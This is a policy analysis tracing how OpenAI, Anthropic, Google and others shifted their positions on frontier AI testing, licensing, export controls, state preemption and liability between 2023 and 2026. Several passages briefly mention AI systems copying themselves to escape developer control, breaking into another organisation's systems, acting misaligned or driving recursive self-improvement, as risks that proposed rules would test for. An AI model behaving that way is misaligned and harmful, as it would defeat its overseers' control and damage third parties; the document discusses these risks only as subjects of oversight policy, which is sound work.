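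A reader who knew only that the administration cared about national security could not have predicted its decisions on chip exports either. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that it stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, contrasts the reversal with the new plan's statement that denying adversaries advanced computing was a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". In January 2026 officials began to consider individual applications to export the H200, another powerful Nvidia chip, to China. In November 2026 they tightened controls to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

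### Google and the Frontier Model Forum

Google's requests on state law went further than OpenAI's. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and did not make this relief conditional on developers taking part in any testing. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major risks. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, with the slogan "test once, run everywhere", under which other countries would accept an assessment in which the developer's own government had taken part.

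Google was more specific than the others on liability. It wanted responsibility to fall on whoever had most control over each step in building and using a system, and wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". OpenAI would have required companies to join its programme to get liability protection, whereas Google's version would protect developers from claims over misuse whether or not they had let anyone test their models.

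Google was vaguer about chips. It objected that the Diffusion Rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which Google is one, and promised a detailed analysis by the May deadline for comments. It didn't mention the H20 or say whether the caps should be removed. It also named no circumstances in which testing should become compulsory. In general, it thought policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long.

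Google's positions were typical. In *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), Axios listed preemption of state laws and a "balanced approach to export control" among the common themes of the submissions it had read. Anthropic was the exception because it said nothing about preemption and wanted stricter export controls.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) shows what its members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) could all support. It recommended more research on how to measure dangerous abilities, cooperation with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's, and programmes for "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts". It left out preemption, liability and export controls. The members did disagree about export controls, but the Forum would probably have left out all three subjects even if they had agreed,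 because it works on technical safety practices and limited its response to related issues.

### The four submissions in the grid

Export controls fall outside the eight-element grid. Within it, the submissions compare as follows.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | None; companies may work with government testers | None at first; a duty to test if evidence shows critical national security risks | None; voluntary evaluations | None; voluntary evaluations |
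| Coverage | American AI companies of any size that join | "Developers like Anthropic" | The most capable frontier systems | Frontier models |
| Trigger | A company's decision to join | Evidence of critical risk | Blank | A company's choice, before or after deployment |
| Assessor | A federal "front door", perhaps a remade AI Safety Institute | Developers under the possible duty; the AI Safety Institute and other agencies for federal testing | Commerce Department, NIST and private evaluators | Government experts |
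| Release decision | Blank | Blank | Blank for the US; opposes foreign "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | Blank |
| Penalty | None; companies that stay out forgo the benefits | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| State law | Overrides rules on frontier model security, at least for participants; no end date | Blank | Overrides laws that affect frontier models; no end date | Blank |
| Liability | Protection for participants | Blank | Falls on whoever controls each step; developers not responsible for users' misuse | Blank |

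None of the companies asked for blocking power or licensing. They differed mostly in the last two rows, where OpenAI and Google asked for legal protection and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's blank cells don't mean that it opposed such protection. Similarly, Google did not mention a regulator in March 2025, but its later document *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested an industry-funded regulatory organisation for frontier AI under federal oversight.

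The bill test separates the companies more clearly. If Congress had taken up a bill that paired voluntary federal testing with an override of state laws on frontier models, OpenAI would have had to support it, and Google could hardly have objected. Anthropic could have supported or opposed it. If the bill had made testing compulsory, OpenAI could have opposed it by citing the words "purely voluntary". Anthropic could also have opposed it by saying that there was not yet enough evidence, but only until a federal laboratory found a critical risk. Neither OpenAI nor Google accepted any such condition.

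### How much the comparison can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic both used national security language, but in the same month they asked for opposite changes to the Diffusion Rule. The language therefore did not determine what the companies proposed, and it does not always signal a demand for weaker rules. Three companies and a trade body are far too few to measure whether it shifts proposals in one direction on average.

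The companies may only have seemed to share a frame. OpenAI wrote about losing a race, while Anthropic wrote about weapons and smuggling, and on Entman's account we should expect people who define a problem differently to propose different remedies. This explains much of the disagreement over testing, but less of the disagreement over chips, where both companies wanted to stop China from catching up and still proposed opposite changes. If "national security" covers several frames, the phrase is an even poorer guide to what a company is asking for.

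A more damaging objection is that Anthropic barely proposed a mandate. The proposal takes up part of one sentence, depends on evidence the government had not yet gathered, and is defended only in a footnote. Anthropic's conclusion doesn't mention a mandate and asks only that the administration "encourage" companies to disclose more. On this view, Anthropic asked for voluntary testing, as the other companies did, and mentioned a mandate without seriously asking for one.

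The footnote cites Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, an October 2024 essay that is much firmer. Anthropic argued that the law should require companies to publish their safety policies, including the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards, and to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also wanted a way to verify what companies published. Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months. It preferred a federal law, which could preempt state laws, but wanted states to act if Congress was too slow. It also argued against regulating AI by use case, the approach Google recommended five months later, because a general model can serve almost any purpose.

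Anthropic had already argued for binding rules at length, so the conditional sentence was not an afterthought. The essay also explains the condition. Anthropic's safety policy applies stricter measures only once a model is capable enough to need them, and the company offered such "if-then" policies as a prototype for regulation.

But the essay also shows a change in Anthropic's position. In October 2024 the company wanted to require disclosure, whatever the evidence about a particular risk, but by March 2025 it wanted only to encourage it. This is a substantive change, which moves the requirement cell in the grid from "must" to "may". The footnote doesn't restore the requirement, because it is attached to the sentence about testing. By July, Anthropic was again writing that leading developers "should be held to basic and publicly-verifiable standards", ideally through a single national rule.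 The four-month lapse looks more like Anthropic tailoring its request to a new administration than changing its mind, though the documents fit either explanation.

The March submissions therefore can't show that either company had kept its earlier position, though both companies suggested they had. Anthropic's public summary described its recommendations as building on its previous policy work. OpenAI pointed to its Economic Blueprint, but that was only two months old, so consistency with it doesn't show whether the company had abandoned Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency.

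## Did companies change what they want on testing and licensing?

OpenAI and Microsoft both changed their positions. Each wanted licences for powerful AI models in 2023 and spoke against government approval in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory government testing, but it did not again call for the government to be able to stop a release. Anthropic went further than OpenAI that year, although its detailed proposal is more tentative than the essay in which Amodei promoted it.

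### May 2023: a licence, and tests a model must pass

Altman made his request under oath, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on 16 May 2023. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman gives three:

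- An agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a licence later.
- Safety standards for dangerous abilities, with "specific tests that a model has to pass" before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
- Independent audits, in which outside experts say whether a model meets the stated safety thresholds.

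These answers fill in the two cells of the grid that companies most often leave blank. The agency would make the final decision on release, and a company that broke the rules could lose its licence. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would encourage companies to behave. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied.

Altman limited the request, though. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology, he told her he did not want one for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted licensing as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which he said might take a long time. As in the essay he published six days later, the strictest rules would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling.

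His written statement was also softer than his answers. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, along with incentives to comply. The "or" matters a great deal because a developer that only has to register can tell the government what it is doing and continue without waiting for permission. The statement also asked for internal and external testing before release and for publication of the results, but it did not mention a pass mark. OpenAI therefore made a strong request and a weak one for the same hearing, and its later positions look quite different depending on which request a reader compares them with.

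Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and also welcomed regulation, but she did not ask for licences. She wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, such as in elections, with compulsory impact assessments and disclosure. The underlying technology would stay unregulated. When Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said, "I don't think so," and argued that existing regulators could act sooner. When pressed on whether developers should need a licence, she conceded only that some tools might "potentially" require one.

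IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, so it had less at stake than OpenAI in rules for the most powerful models. But Montgomery's answers showed that a witness could decline to give senators the yes they wanted, which makes it harder to dismiss Altman's answers as politeness. Altman had also brought up licensing in his opening statement, before anyone asked about it.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, took much the same position. In its policy paper *Governing AI*, published nine days after the hearing, the company backed a new agency that would license the most capable models. It also wanted licences for the data centres that run those models.

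### May 2025: what Altman called "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) is a lightly edited record of the hearing, published by Tech Policy Press. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had just warned that standards are often a "code word for regulations". He then asked how much it would hurt the country's chances in the AI race to follow the EU and set up a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Later summaries changed the part about prior approval.

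"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript instead describes Altman as applying the word to proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. That rule differs from prior approval because a company that must test its model can still decide whether to release it, whereas under prior approval the government decides. Cruz asked only about prior approval, so the exchange belongs in the release-decision cell of the grid and doesn't show that Altman opposed compulsory testing.

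The exact wording makes Altman look more consistent on testing but less consistent on licensing, because a licence is a form of prior approval. His answer didn't distinguish between a clumsy system covering all of AI and a narrow one for the most powerful models, though a sympathetic reader could infer from the words "heavy-handed" and the mention of the EU that he rejected only the first and still favoured the second. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said moments later that he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, which suggests that Cruz had picked an easy target. In his answer, Altman talked about access to training data, computing infrastructure and chips, and then said he was nervous about "standards being set too early". He preferred that the industry work out standards first, which a government body could then adopt.

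Earlier in the hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." The other three, from the chipmaker AMD, the data-centre company CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so Altman was the least enthusiastic of the four about even a mild government role.

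When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". But he also said that, having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far". His answer fits the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March. Between 2023 and 2025, then, OpenAI dropped its licensing proposal rather than adjusting it, for example by raising the threshold at which a licence applies.

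Microsoft shifted in the same way. Brad Smith, its president, agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and warned Congress to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including at the state level, which he said would slow innovation. Smith still wanted American standards, and he explained that NIST usually adopts standards that others have written. He did not reconcile his warning with the licences Microsoft had proposed two years earlier.

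### June 2026: a compulsory evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's next detailed proposal was much more demanding. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June, the company proposed a process that would work like this:

1. Congress makes CAISI a permanent body and gives it money, expert staff and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI is ready, the law requires developers to submit the most capable models to it before public release.
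3. CAISI examines what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It can recommend changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It must publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, even because it has too few staff or computers, the developer may release the model "without penalty".

OpenAI said CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments".

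The blueprint also proposes two other outside checks. Large developers would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether they were following the safety rules, including their own published safety frameworks. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments. OpenAI wanted these to cover what pre-release tests can miss, such as powerful models used only inside a company, and to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

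This was a substantive change from OpenAI's position in March 2025. Testing that had been "purely voluntary" would become a legal duty, so it makes sense to count this as a new instrument. OpenAI also asked for more than Trump's order of the same week, which only invited companies to give the government an early look. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* includes one reaction that OpenAI's document "exceeds expectations a lot".

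### How far the blueprint would bind

The most careful public reading of the proposal is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line markup from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. The markup borrows OpenAI's title. Khan argued that "mandatory" in the proposal comes close to meaning "advisory". Because the evaluator can't withhold permission, she wrote, the evaluator would work as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

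The deadline weakens the evaluation further. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days and two developers submitted models in the same week. CAISI finishes the first evaluation and warns that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer may still release the model, but it has to publish the warning and defend its decision. CAISI runs out of time on the second model. That developer may release its model too, and has no completed findings to publish. A staff shortage would therefore keep CAISI from finishing its work and from influencing developers through publicity.

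Khan said the rule binds developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. A House draft from the same month implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan thought the main constraint would be hiring, because CAISI would compete with AI companies for the same few experts, whereas running the tests is fairly cheap. OpenAI proposed automatic permission if CAISI missed its deadline, and Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. This small change to the text would remove much of a developer's reason to hope for a slow evaluator.

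Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most harms. They are weakest for the catastrophes OpenAI's blueprint focuses on, because a court can award damages after an attack but can't undo it. Khan also recognised that OpenAI's design has the advantage of not placing a single government censor between a company and the public. Someone who fears political interference with AI models more than a reckless release could reasonably prefer that design.

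A developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, and Khan noted that hardly any firms are qualified to do the audits. She questioned whether building a pool of them is necessary. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them all, perhaps sooner and with more independence. The audit would also check only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether it left something important out of its public reports.

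OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. This provision might bind sooner than the evaluation itself. Khan considered it among the more enforceable parts of the blueprint, because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. A developer that wanted federal customers would then have a commercial reason to wait for CAISI to finish its evaluation. But the agencies would need a recognised evaluation, and nobody has yet agreed on one for loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

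### September 2026: when to slow or stop

Three months later, Lehane pointed Congress back to the blueprint as the path to mandatory national rules. He did not ask for a licensing agency or for power to block a release, but he did add some duties. He wanted developers to be required to show that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that break the limits people set for it. If a model under development broke through another organisation's security and reached its protected systems or data, he wanted the developer to be required to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

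The largest addition concerns development. Lehane wanted governments to set shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop, even if that limited the abilities of new models. The evaluation in the June blueprint happens just before public release, when the developer has already built the model and may have been using it internally for months, whereas a rule about development could apply much earlier. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would also have covered "development and release", so on this point OpenAI returned to a position it had dropped.

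Lehane did not say what the safety bars would measure or who could enforce them. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard, as its internal safety policy requires, which for now leaves the decision with OpenAI. He also proposed that the leading developers start writing voluntary standards at once, with or without the government, to complement later laws. As of September the safety bars were a goal, but if Congress gave them legal force, they would be a new instrument and possibly a stronger one than the 2023 licence.

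### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. In the accompanying essay, Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration as a template and argued that AI models, like aircraft, should have to go through technical testing. A summary published with the essay calls for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. It justifies going beyond the disclosure laws that Anthropic had supported by citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system.

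Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to bring in an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review and could publicly disagree with the company. Fines for skipping these duties would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

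Anthropic was less definite about blocking. It presented the power as one of several "possible approaches", separate from the provisions it recommended under any system. A government agency could act if:

- the required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

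The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways lawmakers could restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own judgement of the risk. Anthropic told policymakers that they "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later.

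Anthropic's framework would therefore give the government less control over releases than the comparison with aviation implies. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the aviation authority has certified the design. Under the framework, no official would have to approve a model before release, and the government would step in only after one of the listed failures. The government would have blocking power without a licensing system, and a legislature could follow the recommended parts of the framework without granting even that power.

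Still, Anthropic raised the option of a government veto in the same month that OpenAI ruled one out. The two companies also proposed nearly opposite roles for the government. OpenAI wanted a government body to test models but not to stop them. Anthropic would let the government stop models, but private evaluators would do the outside testing at first. Anthropic hoped that a public agency could eventually do the evaluations too, so that the government could both test models and stop them.

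Anthropic's position had changed in several cells since its March 2025 submission. Disclosure, which it had wanted the government to encourage, was now a duty, and testing no longer had to wait for further evidence of risk. The penalty cell, blank in 2025, now had an entry. Anthropic also had its own reasons to want limits on official discretion. That month, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described an administration turning to increasingly drastic ways to control the AI industry, "and Anthropic in particular". A company in that position might prefer a defined power that a court can review to an undefined one.

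### Has OpenAI returned to its 2023 position?

The table codes OpenAI's four positions on the grid. It leaves out state law and liability, which are separate disputes.

| Element | May 2023 | May 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Hold a licence, pass safety tests, undergo independent audits | "Some policy"; no specific duty | Undergo CAISI evaluation, audits and technical assessments; publish findings | As in June, plus monitoring and notice to victims of security breaches |
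| Coverage | Future models above a capability threshold | Blank | The most capable models; threshold not set | "The handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier |
| Trigger | Development and release | Blank | Public release; audits every year | As in June, plus an undefined point at which development should slow or stop |
| Assessor | A new agency and independent experts | Blank; industry should write the standards | CAISI, hired auditors and certified assessors | As in June |
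| Release decision | The agency | Not the government, at least under a "heavy-handed" system | The developer | The developer |
| Penalty | Loss of the licence | Blank | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Blank |

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed the instrument it wanted from a licence to voluntary cooperation and industry-led standards. The June blueprint changed it again by proposing compulsory evaluation. Between June and September, OpenAI kept the basic instrument but added duties around it and described the companies covered a little more closely. A future decision about how many days CAISI gets, or how capable a model must be before the duty applies, would change only a setting, though Khan's analysis of the deadline shows that a setting can decide whether the instrument works.

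OpenAI's blueprint again calls for the testing and audits that Altman asked for in 2023, but not for the pass mark or the licence. It is better developed in some respects, because Altman didn't say in 2023 how the agency would hire experts or what would happen if it was slow. Under the blueprint, a model that did badly in CAISI's evaluation could legally go on sale the next day if its developer published the result and an explanation.

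OpenAI looks more consistent if the comparison starts from Altman's written testimony. The registration, outside testing before release and publication of results described there are close to what OpenAI proposed in 2026, though the newer version would be compulsory and more detailed. On this reading, OpenAI made its weaker 2023 request, withdrew it in 2025 and then made it again. But the spoken testimony deserves more weight, because Altman gave it under oath to a senator who had asked for specific rules, and when Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, he answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this."

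The bill test supports the same conclusion. Given his position in May 2023, Altman could hardly have opposed Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release of an advanced model, unless he thought today's models were still below his threshold. In 2026, OpenAI could oppose the bill by quoting its own blueprint.

### Can better models explain the changes?

Companies have a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency. The right rules for AI depend on what AI can do, so a company would need to explain why its proposals had not changed as the technology advanced. Altman made this point to Hirono in 2023, when he tied licensing to systems that did not yet exist.

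That defence fits 2026 better than 2025. If licences become appropriate as models approach AGI, two years of progress should have brought OpenAI closer to wanting them, but it moved away. OpenAI could answer that risk can fall while capability rises, if safeguards improve faster. Lehane's remark in March 2025 that companies had become comfortable with their methods of deployment suggests something like this. But the reason Altman gave Schatz in May was that he had come to fear overregulation. That is a change of view about government, and improvements in models are not evidence for or against it.

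In June 2026 OpenAI said it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement and called it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. By OpenAI's own account, then, the technology was getting closer to the kind that Altman had wanted licensed. The defence therefore explains why OpenAI began to ask for binding rules again, but not why it did not ask for a veto.

OpenAI has other arguments for stopping there. One is that CAISI is small and inexperienced, and a weak agency with a veto might block safe models or delay every model. The company wanted CAISI to take on duties gradually and to be able to accept new ones as risks become clearer, which leaves room for blocking power later. Another argument is that frequent, gradual releases help society find problems while systems are still fairly weak. Altman said this to Senator Chris Coons at a 2023 hearing. He also asked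 for licences there, so he evidently thought then that licensing was compatible with such releases. OpenAI repeated the argument in the blueprint as a reason to keep evaluations quick.

Lehane gave the most specific version of the defence in September, when he said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the jump in capabilities. He deserves some credit for saying openly that the company had changed its mind. But for these bills, his statement shows only a move from silence to support, since not endorsing a bill is different from opposing it. Lehane also did not say which bills he meant or which new capability had mattered for each. Legislators often amend bills before a final vote, so the bills themselves may have changed too.

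Politics explains the timing about as well. OpenAI asked for licences when senators of both parties were looking for ways to regulate AI, rejected prior approval in front of a chairman who had just attacked the idea, and proposed compulsory evaluations in the week that Trump asked companies to submit to voluntary ones. More capable models may have caused the shifts at both OpenAI and in Washington, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

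A company can make the capability defence easier to check by saying in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic did this loosely in March 2025, when it wrote that testing should become compulsory once there was evidence of critical risks. Fifteen months later it said the risks had arrived and asked for compulsory testing. Anthropic judged for itself when the condition was met, but readers could still compare the new request with the old condition. OpenAI has not named a capability that would lead it to support blocking power.

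OpenAI's response to a bill could settle the question sooner. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would support serious proposals that raise the safety bar "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". The September Senate draft differs from OpenAI's design in that it would let the federal government block unsafe models. If OpenAI backed the draft with that power intact, its position would be closer to Altman's 2023 testimony than to its June blueprint.

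## Did companies change what they want on state laws and federal preemption?

OpenAI has wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate frontier AI since at least August 2024. But what it wanted in place of state laws changed from voluntary cooperation in 2025 to binding federal rules by June 2026. It also went from resisting state laws to endorsing some of them until Congress acts. Anthropic's position changed less. It also preferred a federal law in 2024, but it wanted states to be free to act first.

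### One national standard could be strict, weak or empty

A company that asks for "one national standard" may want a strict federal law, a weak one or none. Any of the three would stop states from setting different rules. The lawyer Oliver Roberts supported OpenAI's 2025 request in an opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He noted that Congress could write its own standards for frontier models or "simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards".

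It can be hard to say whether a federal law is stricter than what it replaces, even after reading the text. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, was stricter than state laws in some respects and looser in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would have required large developers to bring in a federally licensed verifier every six months. Illinois also required outside audits but had no system for licensing the auditors. But the draft gave developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, the same as California, while New York and Illinois allowed only 72 hours. It capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, whereas the New York and Illinois laws allowed up to $3 million for repeat violations.

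Preemption also determines who can fix a weak rule later. If a federal law only sets a minimum, New York can keep its 72-hour deadline, but if the law preempts state rules, New York has to persuade Congress to strengthen the federal one. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Being able to fix a rule matters more for AI than for most industries, because a standard that is adequate when Congress passes it may be out of date two years later.

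When a law takes effect can matter as much as the duties it imposes. A strict federal law that cancels state rules immediately but imposes its own duties only a year later leaves companies with almost no rules for that year.

### SB 1047 and the national security argument

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should make the rules because frontier AI affected national security and American competitiveness. Joe Biden was still president and DeepSeek would not release R1 for another five months, so OpenAI didn't invent this argument for Trump, although it later restated it in Trump's vocabulary.

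Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. Kwon's objection was to who should make the law, which applies equally to strict and weak bills, so his letter did not indicate which duties OpenAI would have accepted from Congress. Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so if California had followed OpenAI's advice, it would in practice have left frontier developers without binding safety rules.

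Anthropic argued about the bill's content. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including weaker powers to punish developers before any harm had occurred and no new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom, who would decide whether to sign the bill, that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

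Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Opposition also came from outside industry. Roberts pointed out that eight Democratic members of Congress had asked for a veto, and he thought the bill's testing standards were too vague to base liability on. A company could have opposed SB 1047 in good faith and still wanted a strict law, but it is impossible to tell from the argument OpenAI chose whether OpenAI did.

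### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a national standard that would have blocked state regulation of AI without adding federal rules. They put a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. Negotiators agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years, but the compromise didn't last, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

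Amodei had attacked the moratorium in the *New York Times* in June. He wrote that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and that without a federal plan the country would have neither state rules nor national ones. He proposed a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and manage risks, and he was willing to let that law supersede state laws. Anthropic had taken the same position in its October 2024 essay. It was less consistent on compulsory disclosure, which it had briefly dropped in March.

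OpenAI's March 2025 request for relief from state rules was closer to the moratorium, though it included a voluntary testing partnership. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. Passing the moratorium would arguably have given OpenAI most of what it requested on state law, but it would have been a defeat for Anthropic.

Preemption had more support than the lopsided vote suggests. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Its supporters tried again within months, and on 26 November 2025 lawmakers wrote to congressional leaders to oppose reviving it through the annual defence bill (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). The vote did show that a measure overriding state laws without replacing them would be very hard to pass, and companies could plan accordingly.

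### When did OpenAI support the state laws?

In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He did not say when OpenAI supported each one, and for SB 53 the meaning of the claim depends on the date.

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it while Newsom was deciding. In August, OpenAI's Lehane had written to Newsom, without naming SB 53, that California should treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have suited OpenAI, which had signed the European code and had an agreement with CAISI. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules.

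Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations had brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked for a federal law as well. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, dated 3 June, listed California's law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state efforts it supported. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by then, but the governor had not yet signed it.

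Lehane's claim is therefore true of OpenAI's position in 2026, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that OpenAI had helped pass SB 53. A company gives up little by supporting a law that already binds it, and it may benefit if other states copy that law instead of writing a tougher one. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is better evidence of a change, because the law was not yet final and included the outside audits that OpenAI also wanted in federal law.

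### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its current plan "reverse federalism". It works in four steps:

1. States pass similar laws on frontier safety, modelled on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.
2. Developers follow the shared requirements everywhere, so these become a national baseline in practice.
3. Congress writes the baseline into federal law and adds the compulsory CAISI evaluations described in OpenAI's June blueprint.
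4. The federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks.

The third step separates this plan from OpenAI's 2025 proposal, which would have eliminated the state duties and let companies choose whether to work with federal testers. Reverse federalism would keep many of those duties as federal law. OpenAI also described preemption more narrowly. It had introduced its 2025 framework as relief from all 781 state AI bills, but its June 2026 agenda supports preempting only laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". Laws on deepfakes or hiring software would not be preempted.

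A suspicious reader could still see the plan as a way to choose the strictest rules that states could impose. States would converge on disclosure rules that companies already obey, Congress would adopt them, and no state could then go further. Lehane anticipated some of this when he wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he was talking about what states should do before Congress acts. Afterwards, only Congress or a federal agency could strengthen the requirements for the risks that the federal law covered.

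In her markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan raised a different objection, about timing. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence, which can take effect as soon as the president signs the bill. The rest of the blueprint would take years to implement because it relies on tests and certified assessors that do not exist yet, and on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. If Congress enacted everything together, state laws could be gone before the federal system worked.

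OpenAI partly addressed Khan's point in its June agenda, where it supported preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". "In place" could mean that CAISI is testing models and developers are filing reports, in which case OpenAI has already accepted the point, or only that Congress has passed the law, in which case the gap remains. Lehane later asked states to keep legislating "until Congress acts", which suggests the second meaning. OpenAI could remove the doubt by supporting a clause that delays preemption until the federal duties take effect.

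One argument for immediate preemption is that a slow agency could delay the national standard indefinitely if state laws stayed in force until it declared itself ready. Developers would meanwhile have to prepare for two sets of rules. Congress could address this by setting a date for each federal duty to take effect and ending the matching state duty on that date. The clause would be longer than usual but would not require any new science.

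### The four California bills

In the same September essay, Lehane endorsed four bills that had passed California's legislature and were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would require companion chatbots for children and teenagers to have age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits.
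- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI endorsed four bills by name while Newsom could still veto them, which is a firmer commitment than praising state action in general. It had not done this for SB 53 a year earlier. But going by Lehane's descriptions, only SB 1119, which concerns young users, would place significant new duties on a company like OpenAI. The other three deal mainly with assessors, auditors and DNA suppliers. None would let California stop the release of a frontier model or make a developer pass a test.

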